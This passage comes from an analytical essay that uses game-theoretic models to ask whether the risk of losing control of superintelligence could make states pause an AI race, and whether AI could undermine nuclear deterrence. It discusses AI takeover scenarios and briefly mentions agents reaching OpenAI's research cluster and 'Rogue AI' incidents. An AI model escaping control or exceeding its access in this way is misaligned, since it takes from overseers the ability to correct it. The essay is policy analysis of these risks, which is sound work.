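Surveys have produced estimates of the danger, although these are unreliable. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. Neither question set a deadline.

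The second question describes one way the outcome in the first could happen, so its probability cannot be higher. Yet the median answer to it was twice as high. The wording would not have swayed people with firm estimates so easily.

Rendall and colleagues cite another result from the survey, that 40% of the researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This estimate concerns whether such systems will exist, and a system can seek power without getting it. The survey is also three years old. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, while many researchers now expect that within a decade. People who publish on machine learning also have no special expertise in whether a superintelligence could overpower a state. The survey is good evidence that concern about losing control is common among AI researchers, but it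 doesn't give strong support to any particular figure.

### Doubts about loss of control

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts both that AI could defeat nuclear deterrents and that reasoning from superintelligence is worth much. In a chapter of RAND's *The Artificial Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk.

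The answer shows that we should not dismiss a danger merely because we cannot picture it, but it gives no reason to think that this one is likely. Fearon's doubt is also a problem for people who want to race, because a government that cannot reason about superintelligence has no better grounds for expecting a decisive advantage from it than for fearing a catastrophe.

Another doubt concerns speed. Rendall and colleagues report the objection that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production and into everyday practice before it transforms an economy. If human organizations set the pace, builders may have time to find and fix faults, and societies may have time to adapt.

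The argument that slow adoption limits the danger from AI is more convincing for the economy than for the inside of an AI company. A hospital may need years to reorganize its work around a new tool, whereas a developer can run a new model on its own computers as soon as it has trained one. OpenAI's agents reached its research cluster without anyone having to adopt them first. But taking control of a country would require much more than reaching a research cluster, and slow-moving institutions might be a real obstacle to it.

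AI far below superintelligence could still bring a state a great deal of wealth and military power, but a loss of control that ruined the state would probably require AI close to superintelligence. A government that came to doubt that superintelligence would arrive would therefore have nearly as much reason to build AI but much less reason to hold back.

### A disputed probability

Nuclear strategists argue about the chance of war, but nobody disputes what a nuclear warhead does to a city. With AI, people also argue about whether the catastrophe is possible at all. According to the KU Leuven essay, the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, understood their weapon's mechanism in some detail and were working toward something they could test. No one can say exactly where superintelligence begins, or predict from a system's earlier behavior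 what it will do beyond that point.

There is also no agreed way to settle the argument. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent". Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, and when a model does well on an alignment test, they struggle to tell whether training has merely taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

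A builder acts on its own estimate of the risk. Two governments with the same evidence may put the chance of disaster at 1% and 20%, and the first may race while the second stops. When several developers can build advanced AI, the one with the lowest estimate tends to decide whether it gets built, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. That developer may have noticed something the others missed, but it is more likely to have made the most optimistic mistake.

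The KU Leuven essay argues that the perceived danger of AI has been rising, which would make restraint more attractive. Its evidence includes a YouGov poll from April 2023, in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. These polls cannot show a trend because they were only a month apart and asked different questions.

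The events of 2026 are better evidence. Some developers have called for a slower pace, and on 30 September METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to keep treating superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it.

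Much of the evidence that could change their minds belongs to the companies. Cotra notes that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control like everyone else, but would gain much less than company employees from faster development. She adds that these scientists currently know far less about the systems. The people who know the most about the hazard therefore also have the most to gain from believing it is small.

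## How a danger to the builder changes its incentives

Premise 3 leaves open how great the danger to a builder must be before holding back becomes its better choice. Several writers have studied this using one-shot games, in which each side decides once without seeing the other's decision. They mostly find that a moderate danger can make mutual restraint stable, but that the danger must be far greater to make holding back the better choice against a rival who builds.

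### From arms race to suicide race

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) made an early case that AI need not be an arms race. Grace begins with an ordinary arms race. As in the earlier nuclear example, weapons cost 1 to build, but here a state that builds alone takes 10 from its rival instead of 2. She then imagines a technology that destroys everything if anyone builds it. Everyone loses 10, and a builder also loses the 1 it spent. In this "suicide race", a state should hold back even when it knows its rival is building, because building too would only add the expense.

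Few people are that pessimistic about AI, so Grace adds a third game in which building has a 50% chance of causing catastrophe. If the world survives, a state that built alone takes 10 from its rival, as before.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **State builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

In this game, which is a stag hunt, a state that builds alone gives up 1 and has even chances of losing or gaining another 10, so it expects −1 and would do better to hold back along with its rival. But if the rival builds, a state that holds back is certain to lose 10, through either catastrophe or takeover, while a state that also builds loses only 6 on average.

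Grace made up these figures, so it helps to vary them. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is worse than holding back once *p* passes 45%. If the rival builds, building remains the better choice until *p* reaches 90%. If the payoff from catastrophe is −90 instead of −10, the first threshold falls to 9%, but the second stays at 90% because the catastrophe hits the state whether or not it builds too. In this game, a worse catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for mutual restraint but not for holding back alone.

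In TIME the following year, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints, reasoning that someone else might otherwise sprint and would be clumsier. Grace also listed factors that matter in the real AI race, such as how much a slower pace improves safety and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. Later models include some of these factors.

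### How likely must catastrophe be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, credits Grace with the point and turns it into a formula. A state that wins the race with an AI it controls gains *W*, and its rival loses the same amount. With probability *q*, the winner loses control of its AI and both states suffer a catastrophe of size |*D*|. If neither builds, each gets 0. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

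Building against a rival who holds back is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|. This falls below 0, the payoff from mutual restraint, when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The next table sets *W* at 1 and |*D*| at 9 and compares a risk below the threshold with one above it.

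| What the state and its rival do | State's payoff if *q* is 5% | State's payoff if *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| State builds alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| State holds back alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the state prefers building alone to mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it prefers mutual restraint, so the game is a stag hunt. In both cases, however, a state whose rival builds does better by building too, by (1 − *q*)*W*, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. The model therefore supports an agreement to hold back, which is all Papenhausen claims for it, but not holding back alone.

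Hunter Ash, the critic of AI safety quoted earlier, wrote that the case for restraint fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Papenhausen replies that an agreement needs a chance that high only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. This is correct, but Ash was worried about a rival who builds in secret, and a lower threshold does not help against such a rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that any agreement would be unstable because a state could gain so much by breaking out of it. When the chance of doom is above the threshold, a state that trusts its rival to comply gains nothing by breaking out. But Aschenbrenner also mentioned the fear that others will break out, and that fear remains in a stag hunt.

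Papenhausen thinks a ratio of nine to one is conservative, since catastrophe would mean the permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so if they also accept that ratio, an agreement with China should be possible by their own estimates. A reader of the essay objected that for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. For that person, *W* might be nearly as large as |*D*|, and the threshold would rise back toward 50%. Papenhausen answered that governments probably aren't thinking about life extension, but the heads of AI companies might be.

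The formula also assumes that the first superintelligence prevents or defeats any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. In a comment under the essay, Papenhausen accepts that if the loser's AI could also cause the catastrophe, and the danger were high enough, holding back could be the best choice whatever the rival did.

### How much trust does a stag hunt require?

How confident a state in a stag hunt must be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with these, listing the state's payoff first:

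| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their published table matches their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first. In the usual order, it would make holding back best whatever the rival did.)

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, it expects a payoff of 10*t* from holding back and 2*t* + (1 − *t*) from building. Holding back is better when *t* is above one in nine, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, it is reasonable for Katzke and Futerman to claim that the methods for checking compliance could be far from perfect.

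The same paper also gives an example in which a government builds despite the danger to itself. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. The United States therefore builds, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same.

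The required trust rises from 11% in the table to 90% in the example because racing is less harmful in the example. In the table, a state that races is hardly better off than one that lets its rival win, while in the example it has a 90% chance of surviving. Katzke and Futerman would say that the example leaves out war and the concentration of power at home, which make racing much worse. But they also write that a "non-negligible" probability of these dangers is enough to make both states prefer not to build. Under Papenhausen's formula that is not always enough, because a small risk of disaster can be worth taking for a big enough gain.

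The same calculation applies to Papenhausen's payoffs. A state should hold back if its confidence that the rival will also hold back is above (1 − *q*)*W* / (*q*|*D*|). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state facing a 20% risk needs 44% confidence, and one facing an 11% risk needs 90%. A danger just above the threshold therefore makes mutual restraint stable only between states that are nearly certain of each other's restraint.

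The worse it would be to lose the race, the more trust a state needs. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the trust needed rises from 44% to 62%. Papenhausen notes that the threshold, however, does not depend on how bad losing is.

### Hurrying instead of building

Governments usually choose how fast to develop advanced AI and how many precautions to take, rather than whether to build it at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models that choice. Two countries each pick a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI first. That country receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. At equal speeds each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates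 has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the danger of catastrophe.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it costs *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. The report's title names only one of its two results.

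Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and haste raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 16 on average. If one country's haste also caused an expected loss of 17 for both countries, mutual restraint would be stable, because neither would gain by hurrying alone. A country should therefore weigh the danger against only the extra chance of victory, but people who argue for racing often weigh it against the whole value of victory.

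If the rival accelerates, both countries already lose *c*, so a country that also accelerates gains 16 with no further loss. Abraham and colleagues conclude that in every game they analyze, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

They do describe an exception, in which *x* is above one half. The more cautious country would then be more likely to finish first, and caution would be best whatever the rival did. They call this unrealistic, though they also mention that small accidents caused by haste might provoke a public backlash and stall development. OpenAI's training delays after the July 2026 incident show that haste can slow a developer down. But a developer that is careful because care is faster gives nothing up, so its behavior is little evidence about premise 3.

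In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and finds that adding shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

### Leaders, laggards and luck

Roussel and colleagues offer the most useful model of unilateral restraint, because it has separate thresholds for pausing alone and pausing together and shows how much higher the first is. They were responding to critics of the Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a prohibition that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. One of those critics, the American Enterprise Institute, had objected that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

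Two states each decide to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *w*, where *w* is the winner's advantage, so that at *w* = 1 the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each of them *C*. The model has five variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The stronger state's lead in capability | 0 (equal rivals) |
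| *w* | The winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 | 1 (winner takes all) |
| *C* | The cost of catastrophe, where a safe win is worth 1 | To be found |
| σ | Technological uncertainty | 0.1 |
| *s* | The chance that a winner keeps control of its AI | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk from racing is a judgment based partly on the 2023 survey of AI researchers described earlier. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% to represent a wider class of catastrophes, including a permanent loss of control.

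If both states choose the same policy, the stronger one wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% for equal rivals. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Here *B* is 1.5, so the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, and a state racing against an equal rival that pauses wins 82% of the time.

Suppose the rival pauses. If the state pauses too, it has a 50% chance of a safe win and no risk of catastrophe. If it races, it wins 82% of the time but loses control in 15% of those wins, which leaves a 69.5% chance of a safe win and a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Racing therefore raises the chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points, so the state should pause if catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

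Now suppose the rival races. If the state races too, it has a 42.5% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it pauses, its chance of a safe win falls to 18.2%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12.3%, because the racing rival usually wins. Pausing therefore reduces the chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2.7 points, which is worthwhile only if catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

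The paper's appendix gives both thresholds in general form. With *P* as the state's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, it should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *w*(1 − *P*)(1 − exp(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1,

and it should pause against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sw*(1 − *P*)(exp(*B*) − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to equal rivals under several assumptions.

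| Uncertainty and winner's advantage | Pauser's chance against a racer | *C* needed if the rival pauses | *C* needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.05, *w* = 1 | 5% | 2.2 | 53 |
| σ = 0.1, *w* = 1 | 18% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| σ = 0.2, *w* = 1 | 32% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| σ = 0.1, *w* = 0.7 | 18% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The requirement for a mutual pause stays modest however small σ becomes, never rising above about 2.3 for equal rivals facing a 15% risk. The requirement for pausing alone grows without limit as σ shrinks, and halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies it by six.

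Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, one of the two states always builds it, so σ behaves more like the amount of luck in who gets there first. A state that pauses keeps a fair chance of winning when luck plays a large part, but has very little chance when speed decides nearly everything.

### The four worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds" by which choices are stable, meaning neither state could do better by changing its policy alone. The table gives an example of each, with σ at 0.1 and the winner taking all.

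| World | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal rivals, *C* below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Equal rivals, *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal rivals, *C* above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader with an 88% chance of winning, *C* between 1.4 and 3.6 |

For equal rivals, the first three are the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the harmony game. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman produced only preemption and harmony. Roussel and colleagues get the other two by letting catastrophe be worse than defeat, and by having states choose between two policies instead of choosing any level of safety.

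In the subversion world, a leader that would win 88% of the time if both sides moved at the same speed still wins 62% of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. Pausing against a racing rival becomes the leader's better choice once the loss from catastrophe is about 1.4 times the value of the prize, compared with 8.9 times for a state level with its rival. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a pausing leader, and it will do so until the loss from catastrophe reaches about 3.6 times the value of the prize. A state with a big lead may therefore have a selfish reason to pause that its pursuer lacks.

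Whether real governments put *C* high enough is hard to say, partly because the answer depends on which outcome counts as zero. Papenhausen measures gains and losses from the status quo, whereas the winner-takes-all version of this model measures them from defeat. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good on Papenhausen's scale, it is 8*W* worse than defeat, while victory is 2*W* better than defeat, so *C* is 4. Equal rivals with that valuation could sustain a mutual pause in all three winner-takes-all rows of the table of thresholds, but pausing alone would be best only when σ is 0.2. At a ratio of ninety-nine to one, *C* is 49, which is high enough to make pausing alone best in all of those rows except the one where speed matters most.

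A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a *C* of zero, and against an equal rival it races in all these cases. Roussel and colleagues cite the American executive order on AI safety of October 2023, the British summit at Bletchley Park a month later, and the government safety institutes that followed as evidence that governments are growing more concerned. These measures are evidence that governments took the danger seriously, but a government can pay for a safety institute without thinking catastrophe would be worse than losing to China.

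### What a pausing state can expect

The figure of 8.9 is high, yet it depends on assumptions that favor pausing. In this model, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, so its pause is closer to careful development than to stopping. If the pausing state had no chance of building it first, it would face the same 15% risk whether it paused or raced, and no value of *C* would make pausing alone the better choice.

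Roussel and colleagues also assume that a state that pauses and then wins is perfectly safe. If it would instead lose control 5% of the time, with the same odds of winning as before, the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to about 13.8. The assumption also makes mutual restraint look better, because it means that when both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, without any danger. A real moratorium might only bring a delay.

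A pausing state that cannot win might still make its rival safer. In Grace's spreadsheet model, each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and some of its safety work helps the other side. In one example, the rival puts everything into capability. A state that puts everything into safety then has no chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. The example assumes that unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even so, the state does best by working only on safety, because getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of winning without it.

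In this example, unilateral restraint serves the state's own interests, which is surprising given how small the danger is. But the state has little to fear from losing, because it gets the best possible outcome 95% of the time if the rival builds aligned AI. A government that expected a rival's success to mean subjugation would have to enter very different numbers in the spreadsheet, and could easily reach the opposite result.

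More danger does not always make a state readier to pause, either. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, with σ at 0.1, reducing the risk of racing from 15% to 5% raises the threshold for a mutual pause to 2.9, as one would expect when racing is safer, but lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 5.2. This is because a racer who takes fewer chances in the model also gains less ground, so a state that pauses falls less far behind. Premise 3 holds if the danger grows and everything else stays the same. But when the danger comes from cutting corners, which is also what wins the race, more danger also means that a pausing state falls further behind.

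The model also includes only two states and treats each as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a pause less likely, and they point out that an American government facing an election every four years may not do what is best for the country in the long run. Their modeled race ends as soon as one side succeeds, but in reality the loser might continue and build a dangerous system of its own.

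Finally, the states choose only once, so conditional restraint is impossible. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a game played over time, pausing would be rational until a little more safety was worth less than the chance to get ahead.

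## Whether the military and economic gains recreate the nuclear dilemma

Premise 4 is that the gains from AI do not outweigh the danger to the builder. Game theory alone cannot show whether this is true, because the answer depends on the payoffs each government assigns. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to conquer it will assign very different payoffs from one that expects only to end up poorer. For the first government, unilateral restraint on AI would be much like unilateral nuclear disarmament.

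### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the first view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In this account, superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted a hundred hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage.

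That would be a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome any rival and its nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Aschenbrenner also expects any agreement to hold back on AI to collapse, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding. He compares it with nuclear arms control. The treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could have overpowered the other by secretly building more. In a world without nuclear weapons, a country that cheated by building a few could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks a freeze on AI would be more like the second case, since a head start of a few months might be decisive. But if the country that cheated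 still had to reckon with its rival's nuclear submarines, the freeze would be more like the treaties of the 1980s.

American leaders still talk about AI as a race. In September 2026 President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it was important to slow "geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, point out that the American government has also allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The government probably would not have done that if it were convinced that its survival depended on who built superintelligence first.

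Some people who want to win the race accept that the winner would be in danger too. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" both to win and to avert the existential risks that any winner would still face. In a 2025 passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that this combination of beliefs could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. They compare the result to Russian roulette on a global scale.

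A simple calculation shows how an official could get there. Suppose that holding back leads to defeat with probability *p*. Building prevents defeat but carries a risk *q* of losing control, which the official considers *k* times as bad as defeat. Building is then the better choice as long as *q* is below *p*/*k*. An official who puts *p* at 60% and *k* at 3 will accept a risk of up to 20%. One who considers defeat as bad as extinction will accept 60%. But if defeat meant only lost markets and influence, *k* might be 30, and the official should accept no more than 2%. (If the rival might also lose control, holding back looks worse and all three figures rise.)

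Much depends on what defeat would involve, and that depends on whether nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen behind in AI.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A nuclear-armed state that holds back on AI keeps its nuclear weapons. Unless AI can neutralize them, the state is much safer than one that has disarmed.

James Fearon, a political scientist who doubts that reasoning about superintelligence is worth much, thinks nuclear weapons would still deter attack. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he cites North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States has far more warheads, soldiers and money, but it has not been able to invade North Korea safely or make its government give up the bomb. By the same reasoning, a country that AI made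 far richer than a nuclear-armed rival still could not conquer that rival. To do that, Fearon writes, it would need either a first strike that destroyed the rival's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defense against retaliation.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a country with a big lead in AI could achieve this by combining the two. Until now the main obstacle has been cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will lose a spending contest. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while the missile's price stayed the same, the defender would win. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

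The company accounts behind this estimate support a large saving, though not clearly a tenfold one. At the rocket makers Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes between 28% and 48% of spending, and sales and administration take another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, one company's costs would fall by about half and the other's by a little over two thirds. A tenfold saving would also require AI to cut the remaining costs, such as manufacturing and launch operations, by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects some of these further cuts, because the price of components also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

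The attacker could spend the savings on satellites. In some conditions, radar can detect the wake of a moving submarine from space, and lasers can detect a stationary one within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. The radar satellites could also look for mobile missile launchers on land, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike.

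Fearon mainly objects that a disarming strike would require thousands of things to go right at once, and that the attacker could never rehearse it. Defenders can also keep making such a strike harder. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly argue that the ocean is vast and noisy, and that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. The table lists Pimpale's methods alongside countermeasures from both sources.

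| What the attacker must do | How AI might help | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy every submarine | Radar and laser satellites, underwater drones | Deploy decoys, or move submarines into large lakes |
| Destroy every mobile launcher | Radar satellites | Use decoys, camouflage and tunnels, or attack the satellites |
| Confuse warning and command systems | Faster discovery of software flaws | Cut the systems off from outside networks |
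| Stop the missiles that survive | Cheap interceptors in orbit | Fire missiles that change course, or smuggle bombs in |

The arithmetic of a first strike favors the defender. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each.

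The chances would not be fully independent, however, because a sensor good enough to find one submarine might well find the others. A partial missile defense would also make up for a partly successful strike. If one submarine survived and fired a hundred warheads, a defense that stopped 95% of them would let only five through. Five nuclear explosions would still be appalling, and Katzke and Futerman think the United States would not risk losing even one major city to defeat China.

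An attacker might also not know whether its chance of success was 60% or 99%. Fearon thinks this uncertainty would deter most leaders from a planned first strike, though in a severe crisis they might still strike out of fear that the other side was about to.

The disagreement is partly about time. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country could become able to disarm its rival two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and argues that the leading country would improve its weapons faster than the rival could adapt. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) pose a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the US Navy had sent the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class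 submarines on its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues concede that there were very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

Pimpale gives good reasons to doubt that today's deterrents will last indefinitely against a rival with much better AI. But large satellite networks and fleets of interceptors are hard to hide and take years to build, while some of Fearon's countermeasures, such as smuggling, are old and fairly cheap. A nuclear power that paused AI development for six months would therefore have little reason to fear for its deterrent, though it would have much more reason if it stopped for ten years while its rival continued.

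Some countermeasures would make nuclear weapons more dangerous to everyone, including their owners. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might hide small nuclear devices inside its enemy's territory, or program missiles to need no contact after launch. Pimpale expects frightened governments to rely more on launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads have landed. A false alarm like the one in 1979 would then be more likely to start a war. So an AI race could make nuclear war more likely even if it never gave anyone a decisive advantage.

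AI could still give a state advantages short of domination. Fearon accepts that it could help against opponents without nuclear weapons, or in disputes over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. China, for instance, might use AI-improved targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Losing such a war would be serious for the United States, but the country would survive.

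Rendall and colleagues also suggest that espionage could make any lead short-lived, citing an earlier paper by two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025). They ask how Aschenbrenner's plan would work in practice. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

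### The economic prize

A country with no enemies would have no reason to build nuclear warheads, which earn no income, but it would still want AI for its factories and hospitals. Disarming saves a state the cost of upkeep, whereas a developer that stops improving its models gives up future income for as long as it stops.

Pruet and colleagues report an estimate that private AI investment in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024. In 2025 the largest American cloud companies were spending several times that on AI computing infrastructure. The Defense Department's budget for research, development and testing that year was about $140 billion. Investors may not earn what they hope to, but hopes on this scale are enough to create strong resistance to a pause. Pruet and colleagues note that the country with a lead in AI has reason to preserve it even without a military motive.

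How much income a country would give up through restraint depends on what the restraint covers. Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty that would ban only superintelligence and leave most civilian AI alone. They suggest that a country could get much of the economic benefit by spreading less advanced AI through its economy, or by using several systems that each outperform people in one area.

If they are right, the prize to weigh against the risk is only what superintelligence would add to the gains from permitted systems. Under Papenhausen's formula, a state that values the prize at 1 and catastrophe at −9 should prefer mutual restraint once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If both sides could safely get four fifths of that prize from permitted systems, superintelligence would add only 0.2, and the threshold would fall to about 2%.

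Dangerous AI systems are hard to separate from profitable ones. According to Pruet and colleagues, leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together. A model that is better at fixing a bank's software will probably also be better at breaking into it. The biggest profits may also come from systems near the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model from the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if human-level AI needs no more than 2,500 times the computing power used to train the largest models so far.

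However, organizations have not yet made full use of the AI they have. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the institution absorbs it. He compared a military that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If businesses are also slow to absorb AI, a country could stop training more powerful models for a year or two and still grow its economy by putting existing ones to work.

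If a company paused alone, its customers could move to a competitor with a better model. The company might lose most of its business while the country as a whole lost almost nothing. Economic incentives are therefore a stronger obstacle to a pause by one company than to a limited pause by a government that could bind all the companies in its territory.

### A prize that brings its own danger

Katzke and Futerman do not deny that the military prize could be decisive. They grant it for the sake of argument and try to show that racing would then be a mistake. Their reasoning, which they call an internal critique, goes roughly like this:

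1. A race to superintelligence makes sense only if the first builder would gain a decisive advantage and governments know it.
2. To provide that advantage, AI would have to overcome nuclear deterrents and improve too quickly for rivals to keep up.
3. A system able to defeat a superpower could also ruin its builder if it escaped control.
4. Such rapid improvement would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a race would draw resources away from that work.
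5. Rivals who saw the advantage coming would have reason to attack before the builder achieved it.
6. Even if the builder avoided an attack and kept control, the few people in command of the system could dominate their own country.

They conclude that the United States and China would each prefer that neither built it.

There is a good case for linking premises 2, 3 and 4, because the usual route to a decisive advantage could also lead to an AI takeover. That route is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could then grow very quickly, but also warns that a misaligned superintelligence might take over instead.

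But premise 4 shows only that loss of control is more likely in a fast race than otherwise. Katzke and Futerman write in one place that its probability would be "high", but say elsewhere that they take no position on how likely it is. If rapid progress raised the probability from 1% to 3%, premise 4 would be true, but a government might still think the prize worth the risk.

### Would a rival attack first?

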